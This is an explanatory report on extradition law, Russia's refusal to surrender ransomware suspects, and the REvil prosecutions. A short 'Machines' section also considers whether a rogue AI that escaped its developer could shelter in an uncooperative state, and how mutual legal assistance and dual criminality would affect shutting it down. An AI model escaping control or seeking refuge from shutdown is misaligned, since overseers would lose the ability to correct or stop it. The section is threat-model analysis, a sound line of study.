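# Countries that shelter ransomware suspects, arrests abroad, and whether a rogue AI could find a similar refuge

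## How ransomware groups and extradition work

Extradition is the formal handover of a person from one state to another for trial or punishment. If a state refuses, the suspect may remain out of reach for as long as he stays there. Many of the people whom American and European prosecutors have charged with ransomware attacks live in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. Police have caught some others when they travelled abroad. What protects a suspect in a country that will not help, and would it also protect a rack of computers running an AI system that had escaped from its developer? Nobody knows of such a case involving an AI, so any answer to the second question has to rely heavily on the answer to the first.

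In this report, a state is uncooperative in a given matter if, when another state asks for help, it neither hands over suspects or evidence nor takes action itself. It becomes a safe haven when its refusal in practice protects a suspect or a machine on its territory. The definition applies to one matter at a time because most governments are uncooperative about something, and a government that ignores one request may grant the next.

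### Developers and affiliates

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be read without a key. The attackers demand payment for the key, usually in cryptocurrency. Many also copy the data first and threaten to publish it, which gives them leverage even over victims with good backups.

The larger groups split the work. A core group writes the software and runs the servers, while affiliates break into victims' networks and use the software to attack them for a share of the ransom. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Dual Russian And Israeli National Extradited To The United States*, a press release from March 2025, describes how this worked at LockBit, for a time the most active ransomware group in the world. LockBit's developers maintained a "builder" that let affiliates generate a custom version of the program for each victim, and an online control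 panel for managing attacks. Prosecutors allege that the group's administrator paid one developer about $10,000 a month. They say LockBit attacked more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries and collected at least $500 million in ransoms.

The split complicates law enforcement because the people behind a single attack may live in several countries, and arresting an affiliate leaves the software in use. Two LockBit affiliates had pleaded guilty in New Jersey by July 2024, but Dmitry Khoroshev, whom prosecutors call the administrator, was still at large in March 2025 despite a reward of up to $10 million.

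### From the charge to the transfer

This section covers American procedure because American prosecutors have brought many of the best-documented ransomware cases. A case starts when a grand jury issues an indictment or an investigator files a sworn complaint. A judge can seal the charge until the defendant is in custody, and often does, because a suspect who knows about it stays at home. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland* (2026) describes a recent case in which the court unsealed the complaint on the day the suspect first appeared before a judge in Chicago, about a week after Finland had handed him over. When a suspect seems unlikely to travel abroad, prosecutors sometimes publish the suspect's name and photograph and the reward instead.

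Next, someone has to find the suspect. The U.S. Department of Justice's *International Extradition and Related Matters*, a chapter of its manual for federal prosecutors, requires them to send arrest requests through the department's Office of International Affairs rather than directly to foreign police. If the office knows which country the suspect is in, it can approach that country directly. If it does not, or if it expects the suspect to travel, it usually uses a red notice, a request sent through the police organisation Interpol for police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest a wanted person.

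A red notice is weaker than the international arrest warrant people often take it for. INTERPOL's *Red Notices* explains that each member country decides what legal value to give a notice, and that Interpol cannot compel anyone to make an arrest. Some countries will arrest on the notice alone, but Britain sets conditions. According to the British government's guidance page *Extradition*, last updated in November 2025, a 2020 law lets police arrest on a red notice without a warrant only if the offence is serious, the notice comes from one of eight listed countries (including the United States), and the National Crime Agency has certified it.

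A Red Notice flags a traveller to border officers at passport control. JURIST's *INTERPOL Red Notices and the Quest to Balance Justice and Geopolitics* (2024) calls international travel "almost impossible" for the subject of a notice. That seems too strong. Interpol does not make every notice public, a sealed charge gives a suspect no warning, and police have arrested hackers who did travel abroad.

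When a suspect is found at an airport, there is no time to prepare a full extradition request. Most American extradition treaties therefore allow provisional arrest in urgent cases, which means one country can detain a suspect at the other's request before the full papers arrive. The United States then has between 30 days and three months, depending on the treaty, to deliver the formal request. If it misses the deadline, the suspect goes free. The U.S. Department of Justice prefers not to seek provisional arrest when the suspect is unlikely to flee, because rushing leads to mistakes and defence lawyers can contest an extradition over a clerical error.

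The formal request contains a prosecutor's sworn account of the facts, the text of the relevant laws, the warrant and the charge, and enough evidence to show that a crime took place and that the police are holding the right person. Translation alone can take three weeks. The State Department sends the file to its embassy, the embassy presents it to the foreign ministry with a diplomatic note, and the ministry passes it to a court.

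The court decides whether the person can be extradited, without trying the case. For requests that reach the United States, according to a 2016 overview by the Congressional Research Service, the research office of the US Congress, the judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the person committed an offence covered by the treaty. Hearsay is admissible, and most defences that would count at a trial do not. British judges have more to check, including whether the request has an improper motive, whether Britain would be the better place to prosecute, and whether surrender would breach the person's human rights. When the United States requests extradition, its prosecutor cannot argue before the foreign court and must rely on the written account to persuade it.

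If the judge finds no obstacle, the case usually goes to a minister. The American secretary of state can still refuse to surrender the person for policy reasons. The British home secretary has much less discretion and must order the surrender unless one of a few statutory prohibitions applies, such as a possible death sentence without an assurance against it. Between Britain and the EU states, the courts decide alone. The suspect can normally appeal whether a minister or a court decides, and appeals take up most of the time.

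Then officers of the requesting state collect the prisoner. The length of the process varies. The Scattered Spider suspect was arrested in April and extradited in late June, while Israel took from August 2024 to March 2025 to surrender an alleged LockBit developer. Under the rule of specialty, the receiving state may try the prisoner only for the offences for which he was extradited, unless the surrendering state agrees to further charges or he commits new offences.

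### Why a treaty matters

An extradition treaty obliges each country to hand over suspects to the other under agreed terms. Without a treaty, a country may still grant a request as a courtesy, often in return for a promise to do the same, but it is not obliged to. The United States has treaties with over a hundred countries but lacks them with many others, and the Congressional Research Service considers extradition from a country without a treaty "not a likely option".

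An extradition treaty also specifies which crimes it covers. The first American extradition clause, in a 1794 treaty with Britain, covered only murder and forgery. A 1974 treaty with Denmark listed several dozen offences. Most newer treaties have no list and rely on dual criminality, the requirement that the act be a crime in both states. American courts require only that the particular act be criminal in both places, even if the offences have different names. Some treaty partners interpret the rule more strictly and have in the past objected to charges such as conspiracy or racketeering, for which their own law had no equivalent.

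Dual criminality is seldom the main obstacle to extraditing ransomware suspects, because extortion is a crime practically everywhere and so, by now, is breaking into computers. Having a treaty doesn't guarantee extradition. Britain and Russia are both party to the 1957 European Convention on Extradition, but it lets each member refuse to hand over its own citizens.

### A state's own citizens

A nationality bar is a standing rule that a state does not extradite its own citizens, whatever the evidence. The Congressional Research Service calls the right to refuse on this ground "probably the greatest single obstacle to extradition". Britain and the United States do extradite their own citizens, and the United States has long objected to countries that do not. It has had mixed success in changing this through its treaties. The most common older clause says that neither side is bound to deliver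 up its own citizens, while a growing number of newer treaties rule out nationality as a ground for refusal.

A ban on extraditing citizens creates a safe haven only if the government also fails to prosecute them at home. Many law-abiding states have such a ban. Germany's constitution forbids the extradition of Germans except to other EU members and to international courts. Outside the EU's arrest-warrant system, France refuses to extradite anyone who was French at the time of the offence. Brazil's constitution protects everyone who was born Brazilian. Yet none of these countries has a reputation as a refuge for ransomware gangs, for three reasons. The ban covers only citizens, so it would not protect a Russian hacker on holiday in Berlin. German and French law also cover crimes that their citizens commit abroad, so a German hacker who cannot be extradited to the United States can still be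 prosecuted in Germany. Both countries also help with foreign investigations. The U.S. Department of Justice thanks German and French police and prosecutors for "significant assistance" against LockBit.

In international law, the principle of extradite or prosecute holds that a state that refuses to hand over a suspect should try that person itself. *The obligation to extradite or prosecute (aut dedere aut judicare)* (2014), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, traces the idea back at least to the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who wrote that a state should either punish the guilty or give them up. Modern treaties use "prosecute" instead of Grotius's "punish" because the suspect may be innocent.

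The modern duty is weaker than its name suggests, because most of these treaties only require the state to submit the case to its prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges under the same standards as in a comparable domestic case. The duty is still more than a formality, at least where a court can enforce it. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled on Senegal's failure to try the former president of Chad for torture. It held that a state must conduct a real inquiry into the facts, and that questioning a suspect to establish his identity and tell him the charges is not enough.

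The International Law Commission lists the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which covers hacking, among the treaties with such a clause. A newer and potentially wider one is in the UN Convention against Cybercrime, whose text the Council of the European Union has published. Under Article 37, a state that refuses extradition solely because the suspect is its national must submit the case to its own authorities "without undue delay" if the state seeking extradition asks. The convention is not yet in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories and three of the 40 required ratifications in early December 2026. The United States has not signed. Russia, which proposed the treaty, planned to put it before parliament by the end of 2026 with reservations whose extent is unknown, according to Meduza's *Russia asked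 the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

The country with the victims may not want to invoke even a binding clause. The U.S. Department of Justice warns its prosecutors that asking another state to try its own national is slow and expensive, and that it can weaken American efforts to end that state's refusal to extradite its nationals. Giving Russian investigators a file on Russian hackers would also reveal what American investigators know and perhaps how they learned it.

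So prosecutors often wait for the suspect to travel abroad. A country's bar on extraditing its own nationals doesn't apply when a third country arrests them. Prosecutors can also use a lure, a ruse to get the suspect to leave, which according to the manual can be as simple as a telephone invitation to a party. Lures need approval from a senior official, because some countries regard them as a violation of their sovereignty and others will not extradite a person who arrived through one.

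### Machines

Waiting for a suspect to travel is a strategy for catching people, and it is much less obvious what would replace it against software. Discussing that question requires three more terms. Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model; anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model. A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of any person or organisation.

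Extradition applies only to people, so for machines and data states use mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to search premises, seize equipment, freeze assets or secure electronic records. Article 40 of the UN convention, in the text from the Council of the European Union, covers all of these. It also lets a state refuse if it considers that helping would prejudice its "sovereignty, security, ordre public or other essential interests", which gives governments broad grounds to refuse. But a constitutional ban on extraditing citizens does not protect the servers they rent from seizure at a foreign state's request.

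Dual criminality might cause more trouble with rogue AIs than it does with hackers. The UN convention allows a state to decline assistance when the conduct is not a crime under its own law. A state that wants a ransomware server shut down abroad can cite extortion, but if it wanted a rogue AI shut down before the AI had done anything illegal, it would still have to name an offence, and probably somebody who had committed it.

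Protection for a ransomware group's members does not always extend to its machines. In February 2024, police from several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, took control of LockBit's servers and websites, but the group's alleged administrator stayed free. A group's members could also be imprisoned while its machines keep running. Unlike a person, an AI model can run in several countries at once if someone has a copy of its weights. But a large model needs chips, electricity and a company willing to keep both switched on, while a suspect can live quietly in a flat for years. The later sections therefore cover the protection of people first, then the protection of machines.

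## Russia's ban on extraditing its citizens

Article 61 of the Russian constitution forbids the state to deport a citizen or extradite one to another country. The English text on the website of the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation contains no exceptions. Russia therefore cannot surrender a citizen even to a close ally or on strong evidence, whereas Germany can surrender its citizens to other EU members. The ban also covers dual citizens, because Article 62 gives them the same rights as other Russians. The alleged LockBit developer whom Israel extradited in March 2025 was a citizen of both Russia and Israel, so the ban would have protected him from extradition if he had lived in Russia.

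A Russian president could not lawfully waive the ban in negotiations either. Article 61 is in the constitution's chapter on rights, which parliament cannot amend without a special constitutional assembly. So no Russian official has the legal power to grant a US request to extradite a Russian hacker.

Bans like this are common. A British minister told the House of Lords in 1995 that Article 61 was "not an unusual position to take" and that many of Britain's EU partners had similar provisions, according to Hansard (1995), the official record of the British parliament. The Global Legal Research Center's *Law on Extradition of Citizens in Selected Countries* (2013), a Library of Congress chart covering 157 jurisdictions, lists Algeria and Angola among the countries that refuse to extradite their citizens, while Afghanistan does so only if a treaty provides for it.

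### What Russian prosecutors could do

Article 13 of Russia's Criminal Code repeats the ban for citizens who commit crimes abroad, but Article 12 makes them liable under Russian law if the crime was against interests that the code protects and no foreign court has already ruled on the case. Germany has much the same arrangement. This account of Article 12 follows the English version published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, which includes amendments up to June 2009.

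Prosecutors may not need Article 12. Under Article 11, anyone who commits a crime on Russian territory is liable, and a hacker who attacks a hospital in Ohio from a flat in St Petersburg has acted at least partly in Russia. Prosecutors could charge the hacker under Article 273, which covers creating or using malicious software. In one case described below, they charged a man over a program he allegedly meant to use for extortion. A charge like that doesn't depend on a foreign victim coming forward.

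A developer's computers, chats and often his money are in Russia, where the police can seize them without another country's help. Proving a whole extortion campaign would still take evidence from the victims, most of whom are abroad and whose governments may not want to share it.

If Russia did no more than refuse to extradite its citizens, it would be roughly as much of a refuge as Germany. Russia is a safe haven because its prosecutors mostly don't pursue hackers who attack foreigners, even though they have jurisdiction and an offence to charge.

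Russian authorities behave differently when the victims are Russian. *Вступил в силу приговор лидеру киберпреступников на Кубани* (Нейжмак, 2026), a court report in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, describes the case of Aleksandr Zverev, who led a group that sold personal data from police and mobile-phone databases and forged diplomas and driving licences. Zverev fled, Russia put him on an international wanted list, and Indonesia arrested him in 2022 and extradited him. He was sentenced to seven years and ten months and billed more than 2.2 million roubles for his extradition. *Moscow court orders psychiatric treatment for programmer behind Russian Post hack* (Antoniuk, 2026) covers a programmer who broke into the systems of Russia's state postal service in 2021. Police searched his property, and the case went to court, which found him mentally ill and ordered outpatient treatment.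 Russian police can evidently catch hackers, and Russia is willing to request extradition itself.

Foreigners who hack from Russia have less legal protection from extradition than Russian citizens, though perhaps not much less in practice. The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia. The Prosecutor General may extradite a foreigner without a treaty if the other state can be expected to do the same for Russia, according to a 2012 text of the Code of Criminal Procedure on the University of Nottingham's *Extradition* page. But the Prosecutor General may also refuse if the foreigner committed the act on Russian territory, as most hackers living there would have, and must explain any refusal to the other state.

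### The understanding with hackers

Russian-speaking hackers have long assumed that they are safe as long as they leave Russians alone. KrebsOnSecurity (2024), the blog of the American journalist Brian Krebs, calls this the golden rule of Russian cybercrime. Mikhail Matveev, a Russian who worked with several ransomware groups, told fellow hackers on a forum in January 2021, "Love your country, and you will always get away with everything." He also told them not to go abroad.

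Ransomware groups' terms for affiliates usually forbid attacks on the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. According to *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a study by Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence about hackers, operators have since May 2024 also blocked attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. This newer ban can't be both strict and universal, because the same study found that India was the most attacked country in Asia in 2024, with 100 victims listed on extortion sites.

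None of this requires a deal with the government. Hackers can see whom the police arrest and draw their own conclusions.

Some, however, do seem to have dealt with officials. The best-known evidence comes from leaked chats of Conti, a ransomware group that grew out of an older gang called Trickbot. In the chats, a senior member who went by "Professor" gave a list to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and mentioned contacts in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, who wanted information about COVID-19. Recorded Future could not tell whether Professor was an informant or was paying bribes to avoid arrest. Conti also supposedly targeted people at Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, for the FSB, the domestic security service. In July 2020 Conti broke into an American military contractor, and some of the files seem to have reached the Russian government, though outsiders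 don't know whether an official had asked for them.

The evidence for bribery is firmer, because some of it comes from Russian courts. *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank Atlantic Council, discusses an FSB officer who worked on cyber issues and went to prison for taking $1.7 million to shield hackers from prosecution. In January 2025 the Russian state seized $10 million in bitcoin from a former member of the Investigative Committee, a federal agency that handles serious crimes, in a bribery case involving the leaders of a criminal forum. DFRLab reads the officer's conviction as a sign that the Kremlin wants to keep its protection racket going rather than end cybercrime. That may be right, but a court that simply objected to bribery would also have convicted him. The case does show that at least one group of hackers paid $1.7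 million for protection, which they would hardly have done if every Russian hacker were safe without paying.

### The "Dark Covenant" studies

Much of the discussion of Russia as a safe haven draws on three Recorded Future studies of the ties between hackers and the state. *Dark Covenant* (2021) sorted these ties into direct association, indirect affiliation and tacit agreement, and treated the lack of serious punishment as a frequent sign of tolerance or approval. *Dark Covenant 2.0* (January 2023) compared ransomware victims before and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Some groups had declared loyalty to the Kremlin, and Recorded Future thought Russia's well-publicised arrests of hackers looked more like reputation management than a break with cybercrime.

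Recorded Future revised its view in the 2025 edition, starting from Operation Endgame, a campaign that European and American police began in May 2024 against the services that ransomware groups rely on. Russian authorities made some arrests of their own in the following months, which did not fit the idea that hackers in Russia could do as they liked. Recorded Future now describes a "managed market" in which the state protects hackers who are useful to it and gives up others when foreign pressure makes them a liability.

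The study mainly contrasts Russia's treatment of launderers with its treatment of ransomware leaders. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange they accused of laundering criminal money. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced its own case and nearly 100 arrests. An operation of that size takes more than a week to prepare, so Russian investigators had probably been watching for some time and chosen not to act. Vitalii Kovalev, whom German authorities call the leader of Conti, was on the EU's most-wanted list, but Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against him. The company attributes the difference to Conti giving the intelligence services information, while Cryptex provided only money.

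The studies draw on leaked chats, police and court announcements, news reports and posts on criminal forums. The chats are valuable because the writers did not expect outsiders to read them, but hackers may exaggerate their connections even to each other, partly because a supposed friend in the FSB can frighten rivals. Outsiders cannot check claims like the one made in April 2025, when a member of the ransomware group RansomHub publicly accused a competitor of attacking its servers and said the competitor had contacts in the FSB.

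The 2025 study also makes stronger claims in its summary than in its body. The summary lists "direct, tasking-level coordination" between gang leaders and intelligence intermediaries as a key finding, but the body cites "anecdotal evidence" that Conti or some of its members received some tasks from unidentified officials. The summary also refers to a measurable shift in enforcement since 2023, but the study's timeline of Russian enforcement starts in July 2024 and lists eight events, only two of which the company ties directly to Operation Endgame. The study gives no count for earlier years, so it's hard to say what has shifted.

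More seriously, the theory can explain nearly any outcome, since a hacker whom Russia arrests can be called expendable and one it leaves alone can be called useful. Rival agencies acting for their own reasons would produce a similar pattern of arrests. Some Conti members believed that the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards them while the ordinary police were on the Americans' side, which suggests less central management than a "managed market" would involve.

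The three claims in the studies therefore deserve different levels of confidence. Russia rarely prosecutes hackers for attacks on foreigners. This is about as well established as anything in this field, since Western governments have publicly named dozens of suspects and few have faced trial in Russia. Some hackers probably pay officials or do them favours, given the chats and the bribery cases. Someone in Moscow may plausibly decide as a matter of policy which groups to protect, but the evidence for this is thin.

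### Russia's stated position

Russian officials deny sheltering criminals and accuse the West of refusing to cooperate. After meeting President Biden in Geneva in June 2021, President Putin said that Russia had received ten American inquiries about cyberattacks in 2020 and two so far in 2021, and had answered them all. He said Russia had sent the Americans 45 inquiries in 2020 and 35 in the first half of 2021 and had received no reply. These are Putin's own figures, and Russia's answers may not have been useful.

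A few days before that meeting, Putin had said on state television that Russia would hand over cybercriminals if the United States did the same. But under Article 61, Russia could have handed over only foreigners, not its own citizens.

The complaint about Western cooperation has some merit. As the previous section explained, American prosecutors have their own reasons for not sending evidence to Moscow, and a Russian investigator who wanted to pursue a ransomware group might well get no help from the victims' side. But the lack of Western help cannot explain why Russia leaves suspects alone when its own police could seize their computers.

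Russians who share information with Americans outside official channels risk long prison sentences. Meduza's *Russian military court sentences two former cybersecurity officials* (2019) covers the treason convictions of Sergey Mikhailov, an officer in the FSB's cyber unit, and Ruslan Stoyanov, a former police major who had worked for the security company Kaspersky. They received 22 and 14 years, reportedly for selling the FBI files from a Russian criminal investigation of a payments executive. In 2023 a Moscow court sentenced Ilya Sachkov, the founder of the security company Group-IB, to 14 years for allegedly passing secrets to the FBI. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023), the trial was closed to the public, and Sachkov maintained his innocence. Any country might imprison an officer for selling case files, but these sentences could also deter Russian specialists from telling the Americans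 who is behind a ransomware group.

### Two men whom Russia did prosecute

Matveev's case suggests that Russia does not protect every hacker who spares Russians. American prosecutors indicted him in May 2023, accusing him, among other things, of attacking the police department in Washington, D.C. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information leading to his capture. Matveev posted a picture of a T-shirt printed with his wanted poster.

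In late November 2024 Russian authorities announced charges against an unnamed 32-year-old hacker, whom the state news agency RIA Novosti identified as Matveev. According to *Ransomware suspect Wazawaka reportedly arrested by Russia*, from The Record, a news site owned by Recorded Future, the case was in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. He was charged under Article 273 with writing a program in January 2024 to encrypt companies' data for ransom, and faced up to four years in prison. He allegedly wrote it after the American indictment, so the Russian case did not cover the attacks for which the United States wanted him. Matveev reportedly told a security researcher that he had paid two fines, had a substantial amount of cryptocurrency confiscated and was free on bail, but The Record could not verify this.

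The other exception is Aleksandr Gennadievich Ermakov. His patronymic matters because Armenia detained a Russian tourist with the same first name and surname in June 2026 on an American request, according to SC Media's *Lawyers say Russian tourist detained in Armenia over mistaken identity* (2026). Australia had imposed sanctions on A. G. Ermakov for allegedly stealing and leaking data on nearly ten million customers of the health insurer Medibank. In early 2024 Russian police arrested him and his business partner, Mikhail Shefel, over SugarLocker, a short-lived ransomware program from 2021. That November, according to The Record, Ermakov reportedly received two years of probation, and the court declared Shefel insane and ordered compulsory treatment. Neither The Record nor KrebsOnSecurity mentions a Russian charge over Medibank.

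Foreign pressure may partly explain why Russia treated these men differently from the many it has left alone, since Western governments had publicly named both. But being named is not enough, because those governments had also named Kovalev and LockBit's alleged administrator, Dmitry Khoroshev, and Russia left them alone.

The two men may have broken the golden rule against attacking Russian targets, but the reports of their cases don't mention attacks on Russian companies. Prosecutors would have had every reason to disclose such attacks. Matveev had boasted of stealing from drug dealers on darknet markets, and some of those dealers may have been Russian, but the charge against him refers only to "commercial organizations", without saying where they were.

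Other explanations are local. The security company Intel 471 suggested that officials in Kaliningrad were extorting a man with tens of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and predicted that he could pay his way out. Shefel told Krebs that the SugarLocker arrests were revenge because he had reported his former boss's son to the police. These explanations fit the outcomes better than a crackdown would, since one case involved a payment and the other ended in probation. But the evidence for them is only a security company's guess and a defendant's claim.

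Recorded Future would answer that the men lacked a protector who valued them. That may well be right, but the only sign of this is that the police came for them.

Whatever the reason, neither case was a prosecution on behalf of foreign victims. Nor was the case against REvil members. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reports that a Russian court convicted them over stolen card data, not ransomware. Staying in Russia very reliably keeps a hacker out of an American prison, but it protects him much less well from Russian officials who want his money or bear him a grudge.

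### The Budapest and UN conventions

Russia has also avoided promising other states that it will prosecute the citizens it won't extradite. It never signed the main treaty on cybercrime, the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention, though it belonged to the Council from 1996 until its expulsion in 2022. Its main objection was that Article 32 violated sovereignty by letting investigators in one country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data consents. By staying out, Russia also avoided the convention's extradite-or-prosecute clause, which the United States, a party since 2007, could otherwise have invoked for each Russian it had charged.

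Russia campaigned instead for a UN treaty. In 2019 it sponsored the General Assembly resolution that started the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted the resulting UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025.

Article 37, the UN convention's extradite-or-prosecute clause, would oblige Russia, when it refused to extradite a citizen, to give the other country a decision on whether to prosecute him. The clause would give Russian prosecutors no new power, since Articles 11 and 12 of Russia's Criminal Code already let them try such cases. If Russia and Australia had both joined the convention and a Russian attacked another insurer like Medibank, Australia could demand that Russian prosecutors consider that attack, and a conviction over an unrelated program would not satisfy that demand.

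A government can avoid the duty in several ways. The duty applies only when nationality is the sole ground for refusing extradition, so a government might cite a second ground, such as the crime having taken place on its own territory. Even when the duty applies, prosecutors can decline to bring charges. The International Court of Justice required Senegal to conduct a real inquiry under a different treaty, but the UN convention lets a state opt out of the court's jurisdiction when it joins. Russia's planned reservations may weaken the duty further.

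The duty does not yet bind anyone, because the convention takes effect 90 days after its fortieth ratification, which is still a long way off. Even then, the United States, which has not signed, could not use Article 37 to make Russia consider prosecuting anyone.

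## Russia's prosecution of REvil members, 2022 to 2025

The case against members of REvil, a ransomware group active from 2019 to 2021, began with an American request, unlike the cases against Matveev and Ermakov. It is the only well-documented instance of Russia arresting hackers based on information from the United States. Three and a half years later, it had led to eight convictions, none for a ransomware attack.

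### The talks of 2021

Like LockBit, REvil supplied its software to affiliates. IBM researchers estimated that it earned more than $120 million in 2020, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022). In May 2021 hackers attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, causing shortages and price rises. KrebsOnSecurity attributes that attack to REvil associates working with another group, DarkSide. A few weeks later REvil attacked JBS, the world's largest meat processor, which paid $11 million.

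American and Russian officials had begun talking informally about ransomware after the pipeline attack, according to *Chapter 8. Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) by PIR Center, a Moscow think tank. When Presidents Biden and Putin met in Geneva on 16 June, Biden asked Putin to act against ransomware criminals in Russia and gave him a list of 16 sectors, such as energy, that hackers should leave alone. The presidents also agreed to start regular consultations. Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, and Anne Neuberger, a US deputy national security adviser, led their countries' sides of the resulting working group.

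The group had met online four times by mid-July, according to *Mutual Warning*, a paper by the Russian cyber policy researcher Oleg Shakirov. The Americans mainly wanted Russia to act against ransomware gangs. The Russians also wanted to discuss broader matters, such as how to prevent attacks on military command systems. The Americans also had to get their own intelligence agencies to agree on how much to tell Moscow about the suspects. Khramov suspected that the Americans mostly wanted to show their voters that they had made the Russians do something.

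In early July 2021 REvil attacked the software company Kaseya and, through it, more than a thousand other businesses. Biden telephoned Putin on 9 July. Afterwards the Kremlin said that American agencies had sent no inquiries about cybercrime in the past month, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. But that same afternoon a senior American official said the United States had relayed "multiple specific requests" through official channels (White House transcript, *Background Press Call By Senior Administration Officials On President Biden's Call*, 2021). Both statements could be true if the Americans passed names through the working group while the Kremlin counted only formal requests between investigators, but outsiders can't check this.

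REvil's websites went dark a few days after the call, and when the group briefly returned, investigators from several countries hacked its servers and forced it offline. Meanwhile, contacts between the governments improved. According to the PIR Center chapter, by September they were again using their 1999 treaty on mutual legal assistance, which had been largely frozen for years, and the United States had started to send missing material. The chapter says this material also helped Russia move against Trickbot and Evil Corp, but the only arrests it describes are those of REvil members. In October the two countries jointly proposed a UN resolution on information security, after years of submitting rival ones.

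### The raids of January 2022

On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had shut down REvil. It said American authorities had told it about the group's leader and his role in ransomware attacks on foreign technology companies, and that it had reported the results back to them.

FSB and Interior Ministry officers searched 25 addresses in and around Moscow and St Petersburg and in the Lipetsk region. They seized 426 million roubles (about $5.6 million, some of it in cryptocurrency), $600,000, 500,000 euros, 20 luxury cars, computers and cryptocurrency wallets. Most news reports put the number of arrests at 14. Interfax's *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request* quotes the FSB as saying that officers seized the money where 14 members of the group were staying. Meduza's *Russian FSB busts ransomware group REvil at U.S. request* (2022) noted that the FSB had not disclosed how many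 people it had arrested. The next day a Moscow court ordered eight suspects into custody for two months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Court Remands Hackers in Custody* (2022). Those eight were the only suspects who stood trial.

The FSB announced that day that the suspects were charged with "unlawful circulation of means of payment" under Article 187 of the Criminal Code, which carries up to seven years in prison. It said they had written malicious software, stolen from foreigners' bank accounts and turned the proceeds into cash, partly by buying expensive goods online. In the same statement, the FSB described the American tip as being about ransomware, but the crime as involving stolen payment data.

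A senior US official welcomed the arrests in a White House press call, transcribed as *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022). The official confirmed that the United States had given Russia information about individuals and said that one of the arrested men was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline. When a reporter pointed out that Russia would not extradite anybody and seldom prosecuted such people, the official replied that the administration expected Russia to try them in its own courts. This matches the extradite-or-prosecute principle, under which a state that does not extradite suspects should prosecute them itself, though no treaty clause obliged Russia to do so.

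### From a dead end to a trial

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and the working group stopped meeting. In early April a deputy interior minister, Sergei Lebedev, complained that "foreign partners" were in no hurry to send the information Russia needed to charge the men with other crimes.

By late May the case had stalled, according to CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a ‘dead end,’ Russian media reports*, which cites the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Investigators could accuse the men only of using card details stolen from two Mexicans living in the United States to buy goods from American online shops. They had no statements from the two Mexicans and no figure for the damage. One defence lawyer, Igor Vagin, proposed that the state send the seized money to Russian-occupied eastern Ukraine as humanitarian aid and let the defendants work for the security services against Ukrainian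 hackers. Another asked Khramov to help get the case dropped, but Khramov's staff answered that he would not interfere.

Russia had never announced ransomware charges against the REvil defendants, so in May it gave up at most an intention to add them. SC Media's *Russia nixes US charges against REvil defendants as cooperation fizzles* instead presented this as Russia abandoning charges over attacks on Americans.

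The investigators finished their work in early 2023. According to a Kommersant report that the blogger Dissent published in machine translation (*The FBI tried in vain*, 2023), the charges now covered 24 episodes of making or selling counterfeit payment cards. They still included only two actual thefts, with no known victim or amount. Daniil Puzyrevsky, the alleged leader, also faced a charge under Article 273, the malware offence, because government experts had classified a program on the St Petersburg suspects' laptops as malicious. By the time of the trial, prosecutors had added the same charge against Ruslan Khansvyarov.

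All eight men appeared before the St Petersburg Garrison Military Court in October 2023, perhaps because one of them, Artem Zayets, was a retired senior warrant officer. They denied belonging to REvil. According to a court report reposted in Proteus-Cyber's *The military court refused to accept the challenge*, their lawyers focused on the absence of victims from the case. Investigators had never questioned the American cardholders or asked the banks whether the cards still worked. The lawyers argued that if a bank had already blocked a card, it was no longer a means of payment, so using its number could not be an offence under Article 187. They also said that the firm behind the first expert examination had no licence to conduct it, and that the investigator had then rushed through a second one by the police's own experts.

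The judge refused to call the cardholders. A military justice officer told the court that nobody had filed a claim, that the charges did not include any damage, and that the request was meant to delay the trial. Oddly, as this court applied Article 187, prosecutors could prove the offence without a victim. The defence had a reasonable complaint about fairness, but because prosecutors didn't need a victim, Russia could finish the case without help from abroad.

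### The sentences

The court split the case in two, and on 25 October 2024 the garrison court sentenced the first four men, all of whom had pleaded not guilty. Puzyrevsky received six years, Khansvyarov five and a half, Aleksey Malozemov five and Zayets four and a half, according to a second Kommersant report, translated by Dissent (2024) in *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court*. Prosecutors had asked for terms of up to six and a half years, according to Greig's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*.

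The other four, Andrey Bessonov, Mikhail Golovachuk, Roman Muromsky and Dmitry Korotaev, admitted guilt. On 23 June 2025 the Dzerzhinsky District Court, a civilian court in St Petersburg, convicted them of payment-card and malware offences. It sentenced each of them to five years but released them immediately for time served. They had been in custody since January 2022, less than three and a half years, but Russian law generally counts a day in pre-trial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary penal colony. The court confiscated two BMWs, 51.8 million roubles and $497,000 from Bessonov and a Mercedes from Korotaev. The Record reported that it imposed no fines.

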